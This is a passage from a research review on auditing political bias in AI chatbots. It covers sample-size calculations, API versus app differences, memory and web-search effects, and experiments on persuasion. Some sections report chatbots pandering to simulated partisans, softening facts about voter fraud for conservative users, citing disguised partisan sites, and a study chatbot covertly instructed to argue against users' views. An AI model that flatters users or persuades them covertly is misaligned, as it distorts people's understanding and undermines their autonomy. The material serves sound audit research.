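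Researchers could settle much of the disagreement for the releases that companies still offer by testing every dated version from one developer in a single week. Each version would take the Political Compass Test in ten wordings, write essays on the same statements, and respond to matched requests from the left and the right. One fixed judge would score all the texts, and the researchers would count left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced and refused answers separately. If newer models moved left in the essays but right on the questionnaire, the format would explain the conflict. If the results agreed, the earlier studies probably differed because of their prompts, judges or choice of versions.

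### How many prompts an audit needs

Suppose auditors want to detect a rise in refusals from 2% to 4%. They want an 80% chance of detecting it if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The usual formula for the number of independent answers needed in each wave is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.04. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% and 80% that the auditors chose. The result is about 1,140 answers.

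Repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent, because a model that refuses a page once will probably refuse it again. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the repeats are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. With r repeats per prompt, the auditors need 1 + (r − 1)ρ times as many answers. The table assumes that ρ is 0.5:

| Repeats per prompt | Answers per wave | Different prompts |
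|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,140 | 1,140 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 855 |
| 5 | 3,420 | 684 |
| 20 | about 12,000 | about 600 |

Asking each prompt 20 times instead of once reduces the number of prompts needed by less than half, but requires more than ten times as many answers in total. With fewer than about 570 prompts, no number of repeats would be enough. Adding prompts therefore helps much more than adding repeats. The calculation treats the two waves as separate samples, so using the same prompts in both would usually reduce the number of prompts and answers needed.

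Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each prompt 15 to 25 times, which suits a different purpose, measuring how a model responds to one particular prompt. Someone who wants to know whether GPT-5 now refuses the page "Medical abortion" needs to repeat that page rather than test others. Even 20 repeats leave a margin of error of about 22 points if the model refuses half the time.

An audit can do both by sending every prompt once in each wave, then repeating only those whose answers changed, along with some unchanged ones as controls. With AI Watchman's 3,121 pages, repeating 50 of them 25 times would add 1,250 requests, or about 40%. Sending every page 25 times would multiply the number of requests by 25.

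### Keeping an audit comparable for years

A long-running audit needs some fixed questions so that researchers can compare answers across years. It also needs new questions as events change. Cen and colleagues planned their survey around Biden and Trump, but had to add Harris when Biden withdrew. They kept the questions about Biden to preserve the series. New questions are also useful because developers might train their models on published ones, which would improve the scores without changing how the models treat other requests.

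Auditors could keep about two thirds of the questions fixed and replace the rest each year, keeping some of the new ones secret. They would run the old and new questions side by side for a few rounds. If the new set gives refusal rates one percentage point higher on the same models in the same weeks, they can adjust for that difference when joining the two series.

The judge should stay fixed too, and auditors should keep the full text of every answer with its date, model name, settings and any system prompt they used. They need the text to correct old scores if they later find a fault in the judge or in a list of refusal phrases. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer from a University of Pennsylvania centre, argues that such archives should be open to other researchers and that the prompts should resemble what people really ask. AI Watchman does better on openness than on realistic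 prompts, since it asks models to repeat Wikipedia articles and few users do that.

### Who pays, and who protects the auditors

The election study cost its team $33,482, and OpenAI and Google contributed another $11,300 in credits. Dai and colleagues estimate that running AI Watchman weekly for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300 in API fees. Repeating every request to measure chance variation could multiply that cost by up to 100. The fees also exclude the cost of staff, who spent much of their time reading answers by hand.

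Metaxa and Engler argue that separate teams can't sustain this work. They want foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure for monitoring, AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and a future US administration to fund the research through the National Science Foundation. They compare the shared infrastructure to long-running surveys that follow the same families or workers for decades, which governments have paid for because many researchers use the results. Metaxa helped build AI Watchman and so has a stake in the proposal, but the costs and the lost Grok 3 answers support their argument.

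Metaxa and Engler also want legislators to create a safe harbour that legally protects researchers who audit AI systems. Some social media companies have taken legal action against outside researchers, and they expect some AI companies to do the same. A small team might abandon a project after a single threatening letter, leaving a permanent gap in the record. A workable law would need to define who qualifies, how many requests they may send and how they must protect personal data.

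A fault in a shared central system would affect every study that relied on it, much as a single software change may have affected several models' results on 3 September 2024. Using two independent systems with partly different questions would reduce this risk. A company might also recognise a shared system's requests and treat them differently from those of ordinary users. To guard against this, auditors could send some of the same questions through ordinary user accounts and check whether the answers match.

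## Audits of the products people use

Researchers usually test language models through an API, a programming interface that sends questions to a model and returns its answers, but hardly anyone asks about politics that way. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million weekly users, who type into an app or website where the company has added several things to the model, any of which could change a political answer.

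### What a chatbot adds to the model

When someone asks ChatGPT whether a carbon tax is a good idea, the model receives the company's system prompt along with the question. That prompt might include an instruction to give several views on disputed policies. An API test would send only the question, so a model that states a position in the test could decline to state one in the app. Claude Opus 4.7 became more cautious in this way when Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's system prompt.

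Memory gives the model details from the user's earlier conversations. If the driver complained about diesel prices in the spring, the answer may open with the cost of fuel. Researchers who analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 users found that ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Even with memory off, models can often still see a user's full name, approximate location and usage data, according to the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a Princeton study.

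Web search adds text from pages that the chatbot finds while answering. If a campaign group's website ranks highly for "carbon tax Ohio", its arguments may end up in the answer. Filters separate from the model can also block a question or an answer. A filter that reacted to phrases more common on one side of politics would block that side more often, even if the model itself treated both sides alike.

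### Do API results carry over?

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from March to May 2026, sending each identical prompts through the API and the website. The nine benchmarks covered subjects such as school maths, social bias and sycophancy, but not politics. API answers were 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average than website answers, and they agreed across repeated runs 2.1 points more often. For ChatGPT, the difference in accuracy was about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

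Memory and web search don't explain this gap, because Wang and colleagues turned both off, except on Gemini, where they could only instruct the model not to search. They then tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulated system prompts and changing the randomness and reasoning settings. This changed some results but didn't reliably close the gap. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies don't disclose exactly which version of a model answers on the website. Wang and colleagues also used ChatGPT through Enterprise accounts, which most people don't have.

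These results are a reason to distrust small differences between models in API tests. If moving from the API to the website can reduce accuracy as much as using an older model, a lead of two or three points in an API test of even-handedness may disappear on the website. The results don't show whether the websites lean further left or right than the API, because a loss of accuracy has no political direction.

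In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied moderation, meaning answers that withhold, water down or redirect what the user asked for. In October 2025 they gave 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website. Twenty of the prompts were political, such as a question about how to join the Black Lives Matter movement. Two of the researchers and two AI judges compared each pair of answers. The table gives the number of pairs in which one answer was more heavily moderated than the other.

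| Judge | Gemini: website | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: website | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently stricter than the APIs. The direction is the same in every row, but only the gaps Claude Haiku found are too large to put down to chance. Claude Haiku also matched the researchers' verdict on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. A separate classifier that scored each answer on its own found the opposite for Gemini, marking 89% of API answers as moderated and 78% of website answers. The answers did differ in length. ChatGPT's were about twice as long on the website as through the API, while Gemini's were longer through the API. Twenty political statements are too few to settle whether the websites hold back more on political subjects.

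Differences between the API and the chat interface may grow in longer conversations. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the chat interface. Another model, Kimi K2, simulated the user, and two research assistants graded every reply for behaviour such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. The study concerns delusional thinking, not politics, although some conversations began with conspiracy theories about vaccines.

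Kirgis and colleagues used API versions that OpenAI offers specifically so that outsiders can evaluate its chat models. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction. A researcher therefore couldn't use the gap measured on one model to correct the API results of the next. After the two-month reversal in ChatGPT-5's behaviour, researchers can't expect a correction to last even for a single model.

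### The Princeton field audit

The Princeton team tested ChatGPT inside people's own accounts. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, in the last days before the midterm elections, they recruited 160 users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants told the researchers their party, ideology and voting intention, which the researchers didn't pass on to ChatGPT. A browser extension then sent a set of questions through each participant's account and recorded the answers.

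Political scientists on the team chose the questions, which covered the Senate candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and voting advice. One question was whom to vote for in Texas if the user cared most about the cost of living. The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the answers from −3, for those most favourable to the Democrats, to +3, for those most favourable to the Republicans. The researchers gave each judge the four answers to a question as one shuffled set and didn't reveal when memory had been on.

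Asking twice in each setting matters because ChatGPT's answers vary by chance. Suppose its answers to a question about tariffs score 0 half the time and +1 half the time, and memory makes no difference. One answer with memory and one without will differ by a point half the time, so the average gap is 0.5. A study that asked once in each setting would report that memory changes answers by half a point. But two answers without memory also differ by 0.5 on average. Subtracting that gap from the first leaves 0, the correct estimate of memory's effect.

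Now suppose memory raises a Republican user's scores by one point, to +1 or +2, while scores without memory are still 0 or +1. The four equally likely pairs have gaps of 1, 2, 0 and 1. The average gap is 1, and subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.5. This result correctly shows that memory matters, but it is smaller than the true shift of one point. It also does not show the direction of the shift, since a one-point shift to the left would give the same figure. The researchers therefore measured separately how far the answers moved towards each user's own party.

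In the real data, an answer with memory and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Both results are statistically significant, the second less strongly. Memory changed answers to questions about news the most.

An average shift of under 0.1 points could mean that memory moved nearly every answer slightly or a few answers a lot. If one answer in 36 moved by three points and the others didn't move, the average would be about 0.08. In one example of such a jump that the team published, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. Publishing the full distribution of shifts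 would show how common such large shifts are.

The team's other published example complicates one of its main findings, that personalised answers have more partisan slant. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer scored −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so memory moved the answer towards his party but made it less slanted. A larger gap between scores with and without memory shows that memory changes the slant of answers, but not that it makes them more partisan overall.

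Only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers contained an outright endorsement. Both came with memory on, but there would be a one-in-four chance of that if endorsements were equally likely with memory on or off. The other differences were also small. In *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, an item for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Tameez (2026) quotes the finding that answers with memory on were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

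People who persist may get more explicit advice. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a test by the broadcaster NPR in which four of five chatbots listed candidates to vote for when pushed. The Princeton extension asked each question without pressing for more.

The Princeton results are preliminary, and the team warns that the numbers may change in the fuller report it is preparing. The design also measures only what memory adds. If ChatGPT leaned left for every user, with memory on and off, the subtraction would remove that lean. It would also miss any tailoring to the user's name or location, which the model can often see in both settings.

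### Simulated partisans get a stronger reaction

In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026) used simulated users. In January and February 2026, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 played 15 characters, who held five political positions from the populist right to the progressive left and spoke in three tones. The characters discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with ChatGPT-4o and Grok, arguing for their views over many turns without naming their ideology. DeepSeek ended each conversation with one codeword if its character had persuaded the chatbot and another if the character had given up.

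The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations, according to the abstract of *AI Pandering*. Many of the opposing views are compatible, so a chatbot could agree with both sides without contradicting itself. For example, the populist character believed that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal one believed that medical professionals and regulators should determine vaccine safety. DeepSeek also judged when the character it was playing had won.

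Asking every user the same question avoids both problems. At the end of each session, Bisbee and colleagues asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a clear "no" to centrist and liberal characters more than 85% of the time, but to the most conservative ones only about 60–70% of the time. In its other answers, it typically mentioned "concerns" or "allegations" before saying that investigators had found no evidence. Its answers to open questions about the cause of global warming and the harms of vaccines hardly varied with the user's politics. ChatGPT seems to have softened the facts only where the question left room for hedging.

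Recommendations of news sources varied more. The two conservative characters received 95% of Grok's recommendations of outlets rated as right-wing by AllSides, a company that classifies news media. The two liberal characters received 81% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets.

The abstract also describes pandering as strongest among extreme and confrontational characters, but the codewords don't support the part about confrontation. Averaged over the five political positions, confrontational characters reached agreement in 67% of conversations, compared with 87% for sympathetic characters and 82% for curious ones.

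Bisbee and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound, because real users rarely state their views so clearly and consistently. They looked for the same behaviour in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They scored the vocabulary of 7,674 political conversations from −1 (liberal terms such as "undocumented worker") to +1 (conservative terms such as "illegal immigrant"). Each one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in the chatbot's. The chatbots evidently picked up users' language, but repeating someone's term can be a way to stay on the subject, so this is weak evidence that the chatbots' positions changed.

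The 60–90% agreement rate and Princeton's 0.10 standard deviations are on different scales, so researchers cannot calculate how many times larger the simulated effect is. The situations also differ, because a simulated partisan had just argued for a position at length, while a Princeton participant asked a single question and ChatGPT drew on whatever it had stored about gardening, homework or politics. ChatGPT-4o was also an older model by November 2026. The two studies suggest that ordinary personalisation has a small effect on political answers and that a long argument with the chatbot has a larger one. Researchers could test this by putting the Princeton questions to the same version of ChatGPT after simulated arguments and having the same judges score the answers.

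### Slanted sources from web search

A slanted source can affect everyone who asks about the same electoral race, whereas memory changes answers for one person. In September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, published an audit of seven chatbots' answers to election questions. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named no source except a partisan site.

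ChatGPT cited these sites most often, in 70.8% of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2%. The percentages imply 24 answers per chatbot, so each rate has a margin of error of about 20 points. ChatGPT and Grok probably do differ, but the order of the five chatbots between them could be due to chance. NewsGuard also built its prompts around 12 partisan sites, six on each side, so the overall rate is probably much higher than voters would get with their own questions. NewsGuard sells a browser extension that labels unreliable sources in chatbot answers, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

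Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap could reflect a bias toward left-leaning sites, or the fact that the progressive networks published much more often during the period. To separate the two explanations, researchers could record every page the search returned and check whether the chatbot cited left-leaning pages more often than right-leaning ones of similar relevance.

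A single network of websites can influence many of a chatbot's answers. For NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) asked ChatGPT which House candidates in one Michigan district cared about affordability. At the top of its answer, ChatGPT credited the Democrat, Sean McCann, with the most detailed plan and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It belongs to a network of ten sites, each promoting a Democrat in a close race. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited at least one article from the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test. NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. Google's products avoided promoting them, which shows that a chatbot with web search can do so.

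The Princeton design would miss this kind of slant if ChatGPT cited the Beacon with memory on and off. An audit through the API could miss it too, because the API may draw on different sources. Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research compared the sources in more than 24,000 ChatGPT answers to news questions in German-speaking countries. The Decoder reports these differences:

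| | ChatGPT website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations to welt.de and bild.de | about 13% | 2% |
| Rank of welt.de among sources | 1st | 61st |
| Rank of bild.de among sources | 5th | 158th |
| Share of sources from public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |

Welt and Bild are conservative outlets owned by Axel Springer, which licenses its content to OpenAI. That agreement may be why they appear so often on the website, but OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. The average political leaning of the cited outlets was close to the national average, so the prominence of Welt and Bild didn't make the whole mix conservative. However, a list of extreme sites from both sides can have the same average as a list of centrist newspapers. When users asked for a wider range of sources, ChatGPT cited more politically biased and propaganda sites, including one with reported ties to the Russian government.

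### A panel of real accounts

The next audit should measure the effect of each addition separately. Researchers could recruit a panel of users for each major chatbot and send the same questions within the same hour in five settings: through the API, through a new account with search off, through a new account with search on, through a participant's account with memory off, and through that account with memory on. The new accounts would be in the participant's state. The researchers would ask every question at least twice in each setting so that they could subtract chance variation, as the Princeton team did.

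| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| API and new account, both with search off | System prompt, filters and other hidden settings |
| New account with search off and on | Web search |
| New account and participant's account with memory off | Name, location and usage data |
| Participant's account with memory off and on | Memory |

The panel should be larger than Princeton's. A shift of 0.10 standard deviations that only just reaches significance has a margin of error nearly as large as the shift. Recruiting 640 users instead of 160 would roughly halve that margin. Asking ten questions four times each in every participant's own account would produce 25,600 answers per chatbot. The researchers could then check whether Democrats and Republicans get shifts of similar size, which an average over both groups can't show.

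Test accounts with planted memories would be a useful supplement to audits of real accounts. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied political orientation through ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions. In a test account, the researcher knows exactly what the chatbot has stored and can add one fact at a time, such as that the user owns a gun or drives an electric car. Real accounts would show how often chatbots store such facts about their users.

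Panels also carry privacy risks that API tests don't. Of the 2,050 memory entries the Columbia Journalism Review described, 28% contained what EU law treats as sensitive personal data, and most users hadn't chosen to store them. An answer about health policy could therefore reveal a participant's illness to the researchers. The Princeton team let participants read every answer and hide any part before sharing it, and ran software to remove sensitive details. Other teams should do the same and record how much participants hide in each setting. If participants mostly hide the personal parts of answers given with memory on, memory will look less influential than it is.

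The audit can also alter participants' accounts. The product could save twenty test questions about the Senate race to its memory of a participant, which could change both later test answers and the participant's conversations after the study. Researchers should randomise the order of the settings, delete the test conversations and any saved memories of them, and explain this risk before asking for consent.

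Finally, the audit's questions should reflect what people ask. Surveys are a poor guide, since their estimates of how many American adults have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, depending on how the question is asked. OpenAI's estimate from its own traffic doesn't separate political questions from others. Researchers could instead ask a larger group of users to donate their chat histories, count the political questions of each type, and weight the audit's results by those counts.

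Suppose memory shifts answers by 0.20 points on news questions and by 0.05 on voting advice. With equal weight on each type, the average shift is 0.125. If the donated histories contain nine news questions for every request for voting advice, the weighted average is 0.185. Reporting each type separately as well would reveal a rare but serious fault that the average can obscure, such as biased voting advice in the last week of a campaign.

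Donors won't be typical users, and weighting can only partly correct for this. In several hundred thousand WildChat conversations, Bisbee and colleagues found 39 users who called themselves liberal and only 3 who called themselves conservative. Weighting can't make three people represent half the electorate, so researchers need to recruit donors by party from the start. They should also limit how much each person counts, or a few heavy users will determine the weights.

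If new accounts with search off score about the same as the API on political questions, researchers can keep using the API for most tests and use the panels only to test memory and search. If the scores differ, developers should publish political bias results for the product as well as for the model.

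## Studies with human readers: perceived slant and changed opinions

The audits discussed so far measure what chatbots write. Finding out whether an answer seems slanted, and whether reading it changes anyone's opinion, requires human readers. One reader may find a chatbot's answer about a carbon tax one-sided and keep her opinion, while another may find it fair and come to support the tax.

### Asking readers about slant

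In 2025, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, such as whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. They showed the answers side by side, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgements of slant (18 per person and about 6,000 per question), according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

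*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that readers saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats and Republicans agreed on the direction, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Readers perceived the largest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times that of Google's, and the second largest in those of Elon Musk's xAI.

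Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* reports that Grok ranked furthest left when the team repeated the study with models released by late summer 2025. This is compatible with Grok 4's score of 96% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, because Anthropic asked for matching texts from both sides, while Hall's team asked open questions.

The team also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used more words such as "balance" and "complex". Readers saw less slant in them, particularly if they were Republicans, and trusted them more.

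### Can partisan readers judge slant?

Democrats also saw a left-wing slant, which can't be explained by any tendency among Republicans to see one in answers that don't take their side. But the size of the measured slant depends on the mix of readers. If Republicans place an answer three points left of centre and Democrats place it one point left, the average is 2 in a sample with equal numbers of each and 1.5 in a sample with three Democrats for every Republican. Reporting a separate score for each party avoids this problem.

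Readers' expectations can also affect their ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people use one of six models after reading a page that accurately described, overstated or understated its ability. The description still influenced people's ratings after they had used the model. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall reduced this risk by hiding the models' names, but a reader who believes that all AI leans left could see that lean in any answer. Mixing in some answers written by people would show how much this belief affects ratings.

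Tone may also affect how slanted an answer seems to readers. An answer can call the death penalty a complex issue that needs careful consideration, then give four arguments against it and one for it. Researchers could test the effect of tone by adding cautious phrases to a one-sided answer and checking whether readers rate it as less slanted.

Perceived slant is a poor measure of bias when the facts are clear. Hall acknowledges that an accurate answer may seem biased and a neutral-sounding one may be wrong. His example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 wouldn't say whether Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. The study mostly avoids this problem because its questions are about values.

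Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as better than slanted ones, even when the slant favored their own side. Hall infers that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. But readers may also call an answer unslanted because they like it. Having one group rate slant and another rate quality would distinguish between these explanations.

### Models told to take a side

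In most experiments on influence, researchers instruct the model to favour a side. The results show what a model could do if a company or government used it to sway people, which may be very different from what it does by default.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them which. In one task, participants acted as a mayor, divided a budget between four services, discussed it with the model and then revised it. The table shows the average change in each service's share of the budget, in percentage points, when the model's politics opposed the participant's.

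| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |

Participants also discussed obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, which makes divorce harder. The biased models usually moved opinions in the expected direction. But on policies that liberals tend to support, the neutral model also moved participants from both parties to the left, and the liberal model moved them no further than the neutral one did. The neutral model may have been slanted, or people may have liked these policies more once they understood them. Including a group that read an encyclopedia entry instead would have helped to show which explanation was right.

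A model can influence people without holding a conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. The assistant affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

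*Science Advances* published similar results in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people's attitudes moved towards the position of a biased autocomplete tool. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests a mechanism: people using such a tool spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more evaluating and developing the ones it offers.

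*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites experiments published in 2025 by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* and by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* as evidence that chatbots can be very persuasive when instructed to change someone's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues found that long conversations full of information were most effective, but warned that people might not sustain such conversations outside a paid survey.

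Models also differ in how persuasive they are, regardless of their politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 by having them argue for immigration or against a higher minimum wage. Claude models tended to persuade more than the others. Two models with the same bias score could therefore have different effects on their readers.

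### Models left at their default settings

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with models that were not instructed to persuade. While Joe Biden was still running for re-election, 695 registered voters each had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies. Another 240 wrote down their own thoughts instead. Participants divided 100 points between the two candidates before and after.

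All three models favoured Biden in these conversations. His average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points among people who used the models. Compared with the group that only wrote, the gain was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Trump supporters and undecided voters moved towards Biden, while Biden's own supporters stayed at about 93 points.

Potter and colleagues also report that Biden's lead grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. This figure exaggerates the change because they counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as a full vote for him. An undecided voter who went from 50 points to 51 would add as much to his lead as one who went from 50 to 100.

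Undecided voters who received more pro-Biden replies moved further towards him. But the researchers didn't randomize the slant of the replies, and voters already warming to Biden may have asked questions that drew friendlier answers. Comparing the models avoids this problem because the researchers assigned them at random, and the pattern among undecided voters is the same. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, raised Biden's average from 50 to 57.0 points and Claude 3 Opus raised it to 52.6, while GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, made no significant difference. Among Trump supporters, though, Llama 3 had the smallest effect. The results for undecided voters suggest that slant changed their opinions but don't establish it, because the study compared only three models, which also differ in other ways.

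Aldahoul and colleagues tested more directly whether a model's measured lean predicts its influence. They used their survey results to pick the most liberal and most conservative models on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. They then asked 1,523 people about a proposal on each topic, in most cases after a three-minute chat with a model. Some models were told to argue for their measured side, and others only to stay on topic.

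Instructing a model to argue increased its effect by 10.6 percentage points. Without that instruction, the estimated effect was −0.2 points, so people moved very slightly away from the model's side, if at all. The paper's headline average shift of 3.5 points combines both kinds of conversation, so it doesn't describe ordinary use.

The estimate for uninstructed models is fairly precise. The upper end of its 95% interval is an odds ratio of 1.17, where 1 means no effect. In the same study, an odds ratio of 1.48 corresponded to 3.5 points. For effects of this size, points are roughly proportional to the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the upper limit is 3.5 × ln 1.17 / ln 1.48, or about 1.4 points.

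The finding may have more to do with the survey than with how readers respond to slant. Uninstructed conversations ended on the model's measured side only 50% of the time, against 60% for instructed ones. In the survey, each model had to pretend to be a voter and answer in a single word. The resulting score evidently didn't predict which side the model would favour in a conversation, so readers may have seen no slant to respond to.

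### Eight weeks with a covertly biased chatbot

Velez and colleagues tested influence over a longer period and in more natural conditions. In the summer of 2026, they built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and had 3,160 registered voters use it for four weeks. They then gave one group's chatbot a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

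| | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| Change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in ratings of the chatbot as trying to persuade | 0.13 standard deviations | 1.55 standard deviations |

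The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues had added news items and suggested topics to prompt it. Even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

Timing may explain some of that gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but a covert argument could have come weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a natural opening for the subject in the last 24 hours and 0.059 among those who had one in the last seven days. This suggests that the effect fades, though users weren't randomly assigned to these groups.

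The 1-point change in support has a 95% interval from −1.6 to +3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to decide a close election. Users who received the covert arguments were slightly less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it.

The experiment gives good evidence that a hidden instruction about one policy has little effect. It can't measure the effect of a model's default lean, because both groups used the same models and any influence from that lean would cancel out. A general lean would also have more chances to appear than arguments about one policy. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for a week in September 2026, when 5.75% of American consumers' conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only 0.51% were about elections or voting.

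### When readers suspect bias

A slant that readers notice may influence them less. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison showed some participants a short message implying that ChatGPT was biased towards the party they opposed. The researchers then had ChatGPT try to correct an economic misconception that each participant held, telling it to be as persuasive as possible without deception. The message made ChatGPT's corrections 28% less effective.

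Knowing only that a text comes from AI seems to matter less. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved support for policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The effect was about one point smaller when the label named an AI as the author than when it named a human, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the budget study, 54% of participants who used a biased model recognised the bias, and it influenced them about as much as it did the others. This is weaker evidence than DiGiuseppe and Robison's, because only about 100 people recognised the bias and the researchers didn't control who did. Some Trump supporters in Potter and colleagues' experiment complained about the models' left-wing stance and ended up more favourable to Trump. A mild slant could therefore influence opponents more than a strong one.

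### Testing whether a bias score predicts influence

In these experiments, only the pattern among Potter and colleagues' undecided voters suggests that a model's bias score predicts its influence on readers. A direct test would give people answers with different, known amounts of slant. Researchers could prepare five answers to each of 20 policy questions, ranging from strongly left to strongly right, with similar lengths and numbers of factual claims. A panel from both parties would rate the slant of each answer beforehand.

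Fixed texts would work for this purpose because every reader in a group would see the same slant. They may also lose little persuasive power. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

Three more groups would each read one other text, either a page of search results on the same question, a news article about it, or a text on an unrelated subject. The search and news groups are included because people who don't ask a chatbot often use those sources instead. If a chatbot's answer about a carbon tax and a page of search results each move readers one point to the left, replacing search with chatbots won't change public opinion.

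All participants would state their opinion before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later, so measuring only the immediate effect would overstate the lasting one. Because researchers couldn't reveal the slant until the last survey, they should avoid issues on which participants will vote before then.

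The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − R²) / d²

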